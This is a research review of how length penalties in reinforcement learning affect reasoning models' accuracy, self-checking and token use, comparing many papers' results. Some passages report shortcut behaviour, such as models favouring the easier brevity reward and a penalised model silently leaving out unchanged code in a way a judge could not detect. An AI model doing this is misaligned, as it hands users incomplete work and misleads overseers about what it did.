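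### Brevity as the easier reward

Adding a length reward to the correctness reward also hides which of the two a rollout has earned. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of two rollouts, each of which can earn one point per goal. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so a rollout that is both right and short gets no more credit than one that is only short.

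GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, applies the developer's weights, and only then adds the results. A small weight on length therefore stays small even when every answer in a group is correct. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised AIME accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO and kept more responses within the length limit. In a separate tool-use test, a model trained with GRPO without the standard deviation matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the required output format.

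However the rewards are divided, a short answer is usually easier to produce than a right one. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often optimizes for the easier one even if the developer gives it a lower weight. A model can earn a length reward by writing almost nothing. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the easier reward only when the rollout has met the harder goal, and report that this protected the harder goal better than a larger weight did. For a length penalty, that means rewarding brevity only in right answers. Lee and colleagues' bonus already did this in both of their runs with β at zero, but one of those runs still collapsed.

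## What length penalties do to accuracy

Even when a length penalty shortens a model's responses without collapsing its training, it can change how often the model is right. The most direct evidence comes from Nohara and colleagues, who trained three small open models without a penalty and with several penalties at many strengths. They compared each trained model's accuracy with the average length of its responses. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Base and R1-Distill, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The penalties included ALP, DRPO and one by Arora and Zanette, and the tests covered mathematics and programming.

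### A peak at an intermediate length

In most of these settings, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% after training without a penalty, with responses averaging over 12,000 tokens. With a penalty, it scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens. Each score averages 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the five-point gap. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out. One ALP run failed partway through because of a numerical mismatch, but the same settings worked when the researchers restarted from scratch.

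The peak didn't appear everywhere. For Qwen3-1.7B, the run without a penalty matched or slightly exceeded the best penalised run. On AIME 2025, the accuracy of both Qwen3 models rose with length over the whole range tested. Nohara and colleagues suggest that AIME 2025 is the hardest of their mathematics tests and that even the longest responses were too short to reach the peak. That is plausible, but the same explanation could fit any curve without a peak.

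They tested two other explanations for the peak in R1-Distill, and neither accounted for it. The first was that heavily penalised models do badly because they generate fewer tokens per training step and so have less to learn from. But after equal training time, these models had taken more steps than the others and still lagged. The second was that long responses fail only because they hit the test's limit of 32,000 tokens. Doubling the limit left the pattern unchanged, and nearly as many responses hit the new limit as had hit the old one, so many of them were probably never going to finish.

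### Single answers and the most frequent answer

The scores so far are for sample accuracy, the chance that a single attempt is right. Nohara and colleagues also measured mode accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. Mode accuracy generally kept rising with length, even where sample accuracy levelled off or fell. As responses got longer, a smaller share of attempts gave the most frequent answer.

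An invented example with two questions shows how both can happen at once:

| | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: share of attempts that are right | 70% | 55% |
| Question 1: share for the commonest wrong answer | 5% | 5% |
| Question 2: share of attempts that are right | 30% | 40% |
| Question 2: share for the commonest wrong answer | 40% | 30% |
| Sample accuracy | 50% | 47.5% |
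| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |

On the first question, longer responses are wrong 45% of the time, compared with 30% for shorter ones, but their errors are spread over more wrong answers, and the right answer is still by far the most common. On the second question, the right answer becomes more common than the main wrong answer when responses are longer. A user who asks only once is slightly more likely to get the right answer from the shorter responses.

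Longer responses are better for a user who relies on majority voting, which means asking many times and taking the most common answer. With enough attempts, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, which is correct for both questions when responses are longer. When responses are shorter, the most likely answer to the second question is wrong, so more attempts don't help.

The number of attempts needed depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose the user takes 15 attempts at the first question, each 55% likely to be right. If the errors are divided evenly among nine wrong answers, the vote is right about 99% of the time. If every error is the same wrong answer, as can happen on a yes-or-no question, a fall from 70% to 55% in each attempt's chance of being right lowers the vote's accuracy from 95% to 65%.

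Voting also multiplies token use. Fifteen attempts at 12,000 tokens use about as many tokens as 27 attempts at 6,600. Nohara and colleagues compared mode accuracy at equal numbers of attempts, which favours the longer responses if the user pays per token. Their result still matters at equal token use, because extra attempts can't correct the vote on a question where the shorter model's most frequent answer is wrong.

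The idea that longer thinking scatters answers comes from *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025). It treats a model's answers as points on a line, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The centre of the curve lies a distance *d* from the right answer, and the reward is itself a bell curve of width *s* around the right answer. The average reward is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma^2 + s^2)}\right)$$

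When *d* is larger than *s*, this is highest at σ² = *d*² − *s*². Some scatter therefore helps a model centred far from the right answer, because more of its attempts land near the target, but with scatter beyond that point, fewer do. Any scatter hurts a model centred close to the right answer.

That work keeps the model fixed and uses prompts such as "Wait" to make it think for longer. Nohara and colleagues compared differently trained models, so both the centre and the spread of the answers could change. At the long end of R1-Distill's range, the centre stayed in place or improved while the spread grew. At the short end, the answers were also widely scattered, and the most frequent answer was wrong more often, so voting couldn't make up for the very short reasoning.

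This account describes how the errors are distributed more than it explains them. A longer trace has more places to go wrong, and Caldarella and colleagues observed traces that found an answer and then lost it, which would produce this kind of scatter. Some of the extra length may also be padding. When He and colleagues rewarded length directly, their models later lengthened their responses by looping. Nohara and colleagues changed length only by changing the training, so a penalty may also make a model's answers more consistent for some reason unrelated to length.

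### Shortening a model that already reasons well

Most reports of cheap savings come from models that could already reason at length before anyone penalised them. Arora and Zanette started from two models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained them for only 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. The usual summary of their result for the 7-billion-parameter model is half the tokens for less than 5% of its accuracy. The saving varied a great deal between tests:

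| Test | Tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about half as many | similar |
| MATH500 | from about 4,000 to 2,800 | 1% lower |
| AIME 2024 | from about 14,000 to 9,000 | 2% lower |

The penalty strength was 0.1 for the MATH500 result and 0.2 for the AIME result. The AIME score comes from only ten attempts at each of 30 problems, so a two-point loss could easily be due to chance. At 0.4, the strongest setting tested, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped further.

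The penalty accounted for only part of the saving. Reinforcement learning with the penalty set to zero also shortened responses on MATH500 and AIME, perhaps because these models had not been trained with reinforcement learning before. Compared with that run, a penalty strength of 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on GSM8K, where the questions are easier, but only 22% on AIME.

The run without a penalty is also a fairer baseline for accuracy than the starting model. On the training questions, accuracy stayed at its starting level under the strongest penalty but rose under weaker ones. The strongest penalty therefore caused no loss relative to the starting model, but it prevented the improvement that the same training would otherwise have brought. DLER's comparisons with the starting model, described in the previous section, don't rule out the same effect.

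*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tests a gentler penalty, which charges only for tokens after the first correct answer in a trace. Before the reinforcement learning, each model also went through a round of imitation. In one version, called Adaptive-Answer, it imitated its own shortest correct responses. In the other, Format-Adaptive-Answer, it learned to leave out the summary that normally follows the reasoning. Accuracy below is the average over seven tests:

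| Model | Accuracy before | Adaptive-Answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.9% | 49.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 69.0% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 72.1% | 41% |
| R1-Distill, 7 billion | 50.3% | 50.4% | 18% |

Format-Adaptive-Answer cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 29% and lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. (The paper's abstract gives the loss as 1.6 points, which doesn't match its tables.) Some of this reduction seems not to affect accuracy. Teaching Qwen3-8B to drop the summary, with no length penalty, cut its output by 10% and left accuracy at 70.1%. The model has normally reached its answer before it writes the summary.

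All the training questions were mathematical, but the reduction in length carried over to other subjects. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Adaptive-Answer used 24% fewer tokens with accuracy unchanged at 55.5%. On CommonsenseQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it used 30% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.2%.

Results were less favourable on programming and long documents. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, responses shrank by only 11% and accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.7%. On LongBench v2, a test of questions about very long texts, responses shrank by 12% and accuracy fell from 39.7% to 39.1%. A plain cutoff at 8,000 tokens during training shortened responses more on both tests, with no loss of accuracy. The effects of a penalty used in mathematics training can therefore transfer poorly to other subjects, where a more careful penalty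 isn't always better than a simple one.

### Penalising length while the model is still learning

A model that has not yet learned to reason may need long, wasteful attempts to discover what works. Nohara and colleagues argued this in an earlier version of their paper, which compared R1-Distill with a base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. R1-Distill did best with a moderate penalty. The base model was generally more accurate when its responses were longer, and stronger penalties consistently lowered its accuracy.

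Their later results complicate this, because a penalty raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen3-4B-Base, also a base model, by five points. A penalty therefore doesn't always harm a model that starts without reasoning skills. The algorithms may also have caused some of the trouble with the smaller base model. DRPO did poorly on it, but so did ordinary GRPO with no length penalty. Both divide by response length, which is unstable when lengths are very uneven. Relative to their average, the lengths of the smaller base model's responses to the same question varied more than twice as much as R1-Distill's.

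There is another reason to expect the right penalty strength to change during training. *When More Is Less* finds that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that the best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with the model's ability. If so, a penalty that suits the finished model may be too strong early in training, when the model still needs more steps to solve the same problem.

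The link with difficulty is less settled. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports higher accuracy than GRPO with a method that shortens responses to easy questions and lengthens those to hard ones. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that length matters mainly on questions a model solves some of the time. The two may define "hard" differently. A question that a model solves one time in three is hard by most standards but falls within He and colleagues' middle band.

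Developers can avoid the problem by waiting to apply the penalty, as the Kimi team did when it trained without one first. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie et al., 2026) reports that a "lazy" penalty needs no separate training stage. It cut response length by 33% in mathematics while preserving performance, and by 40% in a logic task, where performance rose by 14 points. These lengths are averages over the steps of training, so they show the saving in training compute and don't directly give the length of the finished model's responses.

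Less careful designs have failed badly. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training in which a judge model ranked answers without seeing the reasoning. Rewarding the shortest trace reduced reasoning to zero. A second design penalised traces for being longer or shorter than a target, which reduced reasoning by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty, which set no artificial target. This case is harder than mathematics with an automatic check, because a judge model can rank a wrong answer highly.

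A length penalty can also seem harmless early in training and reduce quality later. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that writes queries, with reasoning traces of only about 50 tokens. Training on quality alone raised its quality score from 65.5% to 73.2% and lengthened the typical trace to 62 tokens. With a simple length penalty added, the score at first reached 72.8% with a typical trace of six tokens, which was about 90% shorter than with quality-only training, for a score only 0.4 points lower. As training continued, the share of responses with any written reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and the score dropped to 64.8%, lower than before training began.

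Early scores in Lee and colleagues' mathematics runs also didn't predict which runs would collapse. After 200 of the 1,200 steps, all five runs scored between 86.2% and 89.2% on MATH500, with modest savings in tokens. The only run that didn't later collapse had the lowest score at that point, and the run with the highest score later fell to about 66%. Arora and Zanette trained for 100 steps and *Correct, Concise and Complete* for 50, both fewer than 200. Their penalties differ from Lee and colleagues', and Arora and Zanette also dropped the division by standard deviation, so their models might have stayed stable for much longer. But a good score after a short run doesn't show whether accuracy would hold up with more training.

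### Losses that an average can hide

Researchers often present shorter reasoning as nearly free. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, for example, interprets its method as a small cost per token and argues that it encourages reasoning that is both concise and accurate. Whether a penalty looks free depends heavily on the test. *Correct, Concise and Complete* trained Qwen3-8B with several penalties on the same problems, and the easier and harder mathematics tests give very different impressions of them:

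| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | Average of seven tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 93.6% | 68.5% | 69.9% | 8,298 |
| Cutoff at 16,000 tokens | 94.0% | 67.0% | 69.8% | 7,633 |
| Cutoff at 8,000 | 93.8% | 61.9% | 68.6% | 6,337 |
| Cutoff at 8,000, then 4,000 | 93.4% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 5,434 |
| Soft limit | 93.4% | 58.9% | 67.6% | 5,954 |
| Kimi k1.5 penalty | 92.2% | 50.2% | 64.8% | 4,583 |
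| Adaptive-Answer | 94.0% | 63.9% | 69.0% | 6,349 |

The seven models' accuracy scores are within two points of one another on MATH500 but spread over 18 points on AIME 2025. The Kimi penalty cut the average MATH500 response from 4,837 tokens to 1,734 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, which many developers would accept. But the model trained with that penalty lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on AIME 2025. Even Adaptive-Answer, the gentlest penalty in the table, lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by 4.6 points, though average accuracy over the seven tests fell by less than one point.

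The run with a 16,000-token cutoff is the closest to a run without a penalty, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 1.5 points. Part of Adaptive-Answer's loss may therefore come from the training questions or the cap on response length, which every run shared. The starting model averaged 17,402 tokens on AIME 2025, so such a cap would cut off many attempts at problems that hard.

Breaking down an easy test's results by difficulty may not reveal the accuracy lost to a length penalty. Adaptive-Answer kept the starting model's accuracy at all five difficulty levels of MATH500 but lost some on harder competition problems. The loss was only 0.4 points on AIME 2024 and larger on AIME 2025. Nohara and colleagues' two Qwen3 models also kept improving with length on AIME 2025, so two sets of experiments suggest that long reasoning still helps on that test.

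A length penalty can reduce accuracy more on easy questions than on hard ones. Peng and colleagues' fixed penalty per token reduced accuracy much more on grade-school problems than on AIME 2025. Before the penalty, their model solved only a quarter of the AIME problems, compared with two-thirds for Qwen3-8B, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. A penalty should do the most damage on questions that a model can solve only with long reasoning, and which test contains those questions depends on the model.

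Scores that combine accuracy with length can make a loss of accuracy harder to see. *Correct, Concise and Complete* ranks methods partly by a score that counts a correct response only if it is shorter than some threshold, averaged over many thresholds. On MATH500, the Kimi penalty has the best score of any method but the lowest accuracy in the table. The published scores are also hard to interpret. Since only correct responses count, the score should never exceed accuracy, yet the starting model scores 75.8 on AIME 2025 with an accuracy of 68.5%.

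Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The main exception is Qwen3-32B, which lost 2.7 points while using 41% fewer tokens. Qwen3-8B lost 3.0 points under the tightening cutoff, which cut tokens by only 35%, so the larger model may tolerate shortening a little better, as *When More Is Less* would predict. But the two penalties were different, and the scores for Qwen3-32B are averages over the same seven tests, so its loss on the AIME could be much larger.

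## What happens to self-checking

A length penalty could lower accuracy by removing self-verification, the steps in which a model checks a result it has already reached. The size of any drop depends on how often these checks change the result.

### How often a check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured self-checking in eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 attempts per model at problems from five mathematics tests, and used another model to mark every point in a trace where a candidate final answer appeared. (Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks.) They counted everything between one candidate and the next as a reflection, and compared both candidates with the answer key.

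More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The rate per reflection understates how useful checking is, because one response can contain several reflections. If each response has five, and 1% of reflections correct an error, then about 5% of responses contain a correction. If rechecking accounts for 2.5 points of a model's 75% accuracy, the model would make a tenth more errors without it. The 90% figure also includes reflections in which the model missed an error and repeated a wrong answer.

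Models also check intermediate results. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to separate "rechecks", which test a result the model already has, from "rethinks", which change the approach. In traces from Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40–58% of the reflective steps, and about 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. Up to 15% may therefore have caught a mistake, well above the rate for finished answers. The comparison is loose because GPT-5 judged these checks, while an answer key judged the checks of finished answers.

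*APR* distinguishes between checking a step during the solution and rechecking a complete answer. On MATH500, the first complete answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill matched its final answer 95.78% of the time, regardless of the problem's difficulty. By the time a model has a complete answer, it has already made most of its corrections.

Models also seem to concentrate their checking on the wrong problems. Kang and colleagues found more reflections on easier problems than on harder ones, and Long and colleagues found that reflective steps took up a larger share of traces on MATH500 than on any of the harder tests where they measured this.

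Both teams tried removing checks while the model was running. Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once candidate answers had appeared, which saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%. Long and colleagues removed checks more selectively. When the model began a recheck, their system looked up similar rechecks in the model's past traces and, if those had rarely found an error, inserted a short instruction to move on. This saved up to 20.3% of the tokens while maintaining accuracy. The tests and models differed, but the results suggest that most rechecks are unnecessary and that context helps identify the ones that are needed.

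### Doubt and correction

A check helps only if the model acts on what it finds. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 open models, about half of which were built to answer questions about images, and compared accuracy with and without each behaviour. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters. In the text models, accuracy was 12.4 points higher in traces where the model corrected itself and 13.9 points lower in traces where it voiced uncertainty. Accuracy differed by only one point in traces where the model considered alternative hypotheses.

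Models express more doubt on hard questions, so these comparisons suffer from the selection problem. To address this, the researchers sampled eight traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 competition problems and compared traces for the same problem. In the reasoning version of the model, accuracy was about 27 points higher in traces with self-correction than in those without it. Accuracy differed by less than one point between traces that voiced uncertainty and those that didn't, so the low accuracy of hesitant traces in the earlier comparisons seems to come mostly from the difficulty of the questions.

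The judge could see the correct answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to label a revision a correction when the trace reached that answer. The label also covers only revisions, so it excludes checks that confirmed a result. By these figures, a penalty that removed expressions of doubt would reduce accuracy only slightly, while one that removed corrections could reduce it a lot. But a model has to run a check to detect whether anything needs correcting.

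Reasoning models seem to benefit from being able to recover from their mistakes. In competition-mathematics traces where the judge found at least one reasoning error, they still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models.

### Rechecks as training material

Rechecking can also help indirectly, through the traces that other models learn from. Kang and colleagues built six training sets from correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, cutting the traces after the first appearance for one set, after the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two ordinary models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate each set. Every set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered about twice as many problems as the set with the longest.

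The models that imitated the longest traces still scored 4.05 points higher than those that imitated the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose the model to several routes to the same result.

This result comes from imitation learning, so it doesn't show that a length penalty in reinforcement learning makes first answers worse. But developers often train small models on the traces of larger ones. If the larger model has learned to leave out its rechecks, the smaller one may learn less from its traces, even though they are just as correct.

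### Waste or insurance

A check that confirms a right answer leaves that answer no better than before. Insurance also pays nothing in most years, and whether it is worth buying depends on the risk and the price. Suppose the current answer is right with probability *q*. A check corrects a wrong answer with probability *f* and spoils a right one with probability *b*. It changes accuracy by

$$(1-q)\,f - q\,b$$

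At a charge of *c* per token, a check of *n* tokens is worth making if this is more than *cn*. The table uses invented values, with *b* at 1% throughout:

| Check | Answer wrong beforehand | Wrong answers it corrects | Checks that change nothing | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 40% | 50% | 79% | +19.4 points |
| Medium question | 10% | 50% | 94% | +4.1 points |
| Medium question, checked again | 5.9% | 10% | 98% | −0.4 points |
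| Easy question | 1% | 50% | 99% | −0.5 points |

At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 300-token check reduces the reward by 0.03, equivalent to three percentage points of accuracy. The check on the medium question is therefore worth making, although 94% of such checks change nothing. Repeating it lowers accuracy even without a length penalty, because the remaining errors are ones the model has already missed once, and each new check adds a small risk that the model will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

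If the length penalty doubles, the deduction for checking rises to six points, and training will discourage the useful check as well. The model will then make about four more errors per hundred answers.

The length penalties that researchers use are well above the average value of rechecking. In a hypothetical trace of 10,000 tokens, suppose the 3,000 tokens after the first candidate answer raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Each of those tokens then adds about 0.000008 to accuracy on average. The penalty used by He and colleagues, about 0.00016 per token, is some 20 times as large. Under such a penalty, the model maximises its reward by dropping nearly all of its rechecking, unless it can recognise the few cases where an error is likely.

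Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much an error harms the user, but the reward penalizes every error equally. Checking may also be more valuable than results on ordinary test questions suggest. Zhou and colleagues' model nearly always recovered from a false statement inserted into its trace, as long as it could continue reasoning. Some of the tokens it used to recover would have looked like unnecessary checking in a trace without the inserted error.

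### What a penalty on the whole trace removes

Arora and Zanette's penalty cut backtracking, in which a model stops and goes back over its work, from an average of 19.14 times per MATH500 answer to 6.39. Shorter answers have less room for backtracking, which explains part of the drop.

A 2026 experiment that applied the same penalty to Qwen3-4B suggests that shorter answers don't fully explain the drop in self-checking. As training went on, the model wrote "wait" less often per token as well as per answer. Among correct answers to the same training question, the longest tended to use the word at a higher rate than the shortest, so rewarding short answers also discouraged the model from stopping to reconsider.

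A penalty on the whole trace is fairly selective in what it removes. In *APR*'s measurements, about 40% of the small R1-Distill's reasoning came after its final answer had first appeared. In the version that the DLER team trained with a plain cutoff, the share was 23%, and responses were about half as long. By a rough calculation, the text after the answer lost about 70% of its tokens, and the text before it a little under 40%. The test sets behind the two shares differed slightly, but the gap is large. The training rewarded right answers only if they fit within a limit, without marking which tokens were redundant.

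Some rechecking survives a length penalty. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the models that Arora and Zanette had released. The model trained with the mildest penalty they tested gave longer answers to 6% of MATH500 questions than it had before that training. They traced many of these longer answers to reflections that merely affirm earlier work, typically ending with a phrase such as "that's correct". They averaged only three responses per question, so chance probably accounts for some of the increases.

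They also noticed that models usually gave "wait" a lower probability when it opened such a reflection than when it opened another kind. Blocking "wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the small R1-Distill's output by 18.7% and Qwen3-32B's by 8.4%, with almost no change in accuracy and no training. The model's probabilities therefore carry some information about which checks it could skip.

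### Shortcuts outside mathematics

A length penalty can also change how a model approaches a task. Researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors there were. The original model answered correctly 94% of the time, by reciting the text and checking each word. After 100 training steps on mathematics with a penalty strength of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its wrong answers, it had considered whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors.

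The model chose the quicker method at the start of the trace, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as the length of its checks. Prompting it to go step by step brought back the word-by-word method, so the model could still check carefully but no longer did so by default.

The evidence is thin. Each percentage comes from about 100 attempts, and a gap of ten points between two such samples would arise by chance about one time in 40. All the attempts used the same text with the same misspelling. The baseline was the model before any of this training, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

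In a set of programming tasks, a more heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B had to move one function out of a class (a larger block of code) and return the complete result. It moved the function correctly, but on two of the tasks it often stopped rewriting the class where the function had been and left out the rest, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later part did need an edit, the model's performance recovered fully.

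The model had done the part that required thought, but it had saved tokens by not copying some of the existing code. A user who pasted the result into a program would have lost working code. A judge model that read the trace could not detect the decision to leave code out.

### Charging only for redundant steps

Several teams have tried to preserve useful reasoning by penalising only or mostly the steps that seem redundant. But it is hard to recognise those steps automatically, thousands of times in each training run.

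**Progress towards the answer.** Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how much each step helps. Their method, SWAP, divides a trace into steps of about 350 tokens and computes, after each one, the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A step earns a progress reward if it raises this above its previous peak. If the response is right but longer than the median right answer in its group, it also incurs a total charge of

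$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

where *L* is its length, the target is the median, and λ is 1 in their experiments. SWAP divides the charge among the steps in proportion to exp(−*g*/τ), where *g* is the step's gain in log probability and τ is a constant. In this invented example, τ is 1, the response has 1,400 tokens and the target is 1,000, so the total charge is 0.4:

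| Step | Gain in log probability | Share of the charge | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up an equation | 1.0 | 13% | 0.05 |
| Checks the equation | 0 | 37% | 0.15 |
| Solves it | 1.0 | 13% | 0.05 |
| Checks the solution | 0 | 37% | 0.15 |

The length penalty has little effect on a check that catches a mistake, because the check raises the probability of the correct answer. It most strongly discourages checks that confirm earlier work, whether they are sensible precautions or the tenth repetition. Steps are also less cleanly separated than the table suggests, because each token's advantage includes the rewards of all later steps. A useful step that leads into a long string of useless ones is therefore partly penalized for them.

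**Position in the trace.** *APR* charges only for reasoning after the final answer has first appeared:

$$R = C\,(1 - \beta \times \text{tokens after the answer})$$

A simple rule identifies the earliest sentence that contains the final answer and either uses a concluding phrase or comes just before a check. With β at 0.0002, the value used for the smaller of two models, a correct response that uses 1,400 tokens to recheck its answer receives a reward of 0.72, compared with 1 if it uses those tokens on the solution itself.

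If a recheck changes the answer, the count restarts from the new one. The model is therefore penalized only for checks that confirm its answer, which lowers the average penalty for checking but doesn't eliminate it. On the medium question above, a 300-token check would incur a penalty of 0.06 whenever it confirmed a right answer, or about 0.053 on average. Its expected gain is 0.041, so training would still discourage it.

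**Particular words.** Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, count words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Their method, ARLCP, extends Arora and Zanette's formula so that a right answer loses reward both for using more of these words than other right answers in its group and for being longer:

$$R = C\,\big(1 - \alpha_1\,\sigma(z_{\text{words}}) - \alpha_2\,\sigma(z_{\text{length}})\big)$$

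Each *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average for right answers. The two weights always add up to 0.2. The weight on words is 0.05 for a response with up to 40 of them, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80.

Yu and colleagues say their weighting permits more reflection on complex problems, which they identify by the number of reflection words such as "wait". But the weights do the opposite, because they penalize reflection more heavily as that number rises. Counting words also can't distinguish a useful "wait" from an idle one, and a model could learn to make the same check in different words.

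In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) adjust an existing token-level penalty, DECS, for each passage. A small text classifier labels each passage as reasoning, execution, revision, or some combination. The penalty is 10% smaller for passages labeled only as reasoning and 10% larger for passages that repeat an earlier sentence exactly. There is no label for checking, so a check can fall under any of the three, and it gets the larger penalty only if it is such a repeat.

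### What the targeted penalties gained

Three of the four methods report large savings together with higher accuracy, averaged over five mathematics tests. The starting models are the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of R1-Distill:

| Method | Parameters | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAP | 1.5 billion | −64.3% | +5.7 points |
| SWAP | 7 billion | −50.8% | +2.6 points |
| *APR* | 1.5 billion | −52.8% | +7.3 points |
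| *APR* | 7 billion | −56.7% | +6.4 points |
| ARLCP | 1.5 billion | −53.1% | +5.8 points |
| ARLCP | 7 billion | −35.0% | +2.7 points |

These are again comparisons with the model before training, and the token limit during testing also affects the results. The tests in *APR* stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, and 351 of the smaller starting model's 480 attempts at AIME 2024 hit that limit while the model was still thinking. A model that learns to finish in time gains accuracy without reasoning any better. On MATH500, where far fewer attempts hit the limit, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.7% after training.

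Experiments that remove one part of a method at a time are more informative. Li and colleagues trained several variants of SWAP on the smaller model:

| Training | MATH500 | Average of five tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.4% | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole trace | 79.5% | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Progress reward, no length penalty | 85.7% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
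| Progress reward, charge spread evenly | 86.4% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 86.5% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

The whole-trace penalty shortened traces by more than 56% and lowered the MATH500 score by 3.9 points, a drop that Li and colleagues attribute to the removal of essential steps. The average score across all five tests still rose by 0.9 points, with the largest gain on olympiad problems. If the penalty did remove essential steps, this hurt scores more on the easier problems than on most of the harder ones.

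Most of SWAP's accuracy gain comes from the progress reward, which works even without a length penalty. Aiming the penalty at unhelpful steps, instead of spreading it evenly, cut token use by another quarter and left average accuracy unchanged.

Yu and colleagues also tested their two penalties separately on the smaller model. Penalizing only reflection words cut length by 29.6% and raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while penalizing only length cut it by 58.1% and raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Discouraging reflection words therefore seems safer than discouraging tokens in general, which fits the finding that expressing doubt has little to do with being right. But the length-only model's responses were also much shorter, which may partly explain its smaller accuracy gain.

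*APR* also compares its own models, trained with a targeted penalty, with DLER's, which were trained with a plain cutoff and were more accurate. At 1.5 billion parameters, DLER's model averaged 54.9% with 2,508 tokens, against 52.0% with 2,449 for *APR*'s. At 7 billion, DLER's model was again three points more accurate at nearly the same length. The smaller DLER model also did more rechecking, with 23% of its reasoning coming after the answer, compared with 14% for *APR*'s. The training runs differed in many ways, so the extra rechecking may not explain the higher accuracy. Still, a targeted penalty can remove more redundant text than a plain cutoff and produce a less accurate model.

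Phase-conditioned shaping has the fairest baseline, because Chen and colleagues compared it with a model they had already trained under DECS. The additional benefit was small. On six tests of mathematics and science, responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 3.1% shorter, and single-attempt accuracy stayed at about 62.07%. The share of questions the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. A version that only added an extra penalty for repeated sentences shortened responses by almost nothing, so the labels accounted for some of the reduction.

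In one example, the shorter trace kept its checks. The problem asks for pairs of numbers that satisfy an equation, and both models reached the right answer, 162. The DECS model swapped the two numbers while testing a pair and got a contradiction. It then went over its algebra repeatedly before it found the mistake, and used 9,559 tokens. The other model kept the numbers in the right order, tested all six candidate pairs and used 2,754 tokens. Most of the extra tokens in the longer trace went to recovering from one faulty check. Over 16 attempts at the problem, the difference in average length was much smaller. The DECS model averaged 7,685 tokens and got 13 answers right, while the other model averaged 6,692 and got all 16 right.

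## Effort settings and token costs in released frontier models

Several developers of open models much larger than those in the controlled experiments have described their own length penalties. Some let users control how long the model thinks with an effort setting, such as low, high or max, that the model has learned to follow. The developers' reports describe how they apply penalties at scale in more detail than how the penalties affect accuracy.

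### The penalties developers describe

DeepSeek has acknowledged that a length penalty reduced its model's accuracy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model's published scores were lower than it could achieve, partly because of a "length constraint reward model", and that scores improved further without the restriction. In return, the model matched Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with substantially fewer tokens.

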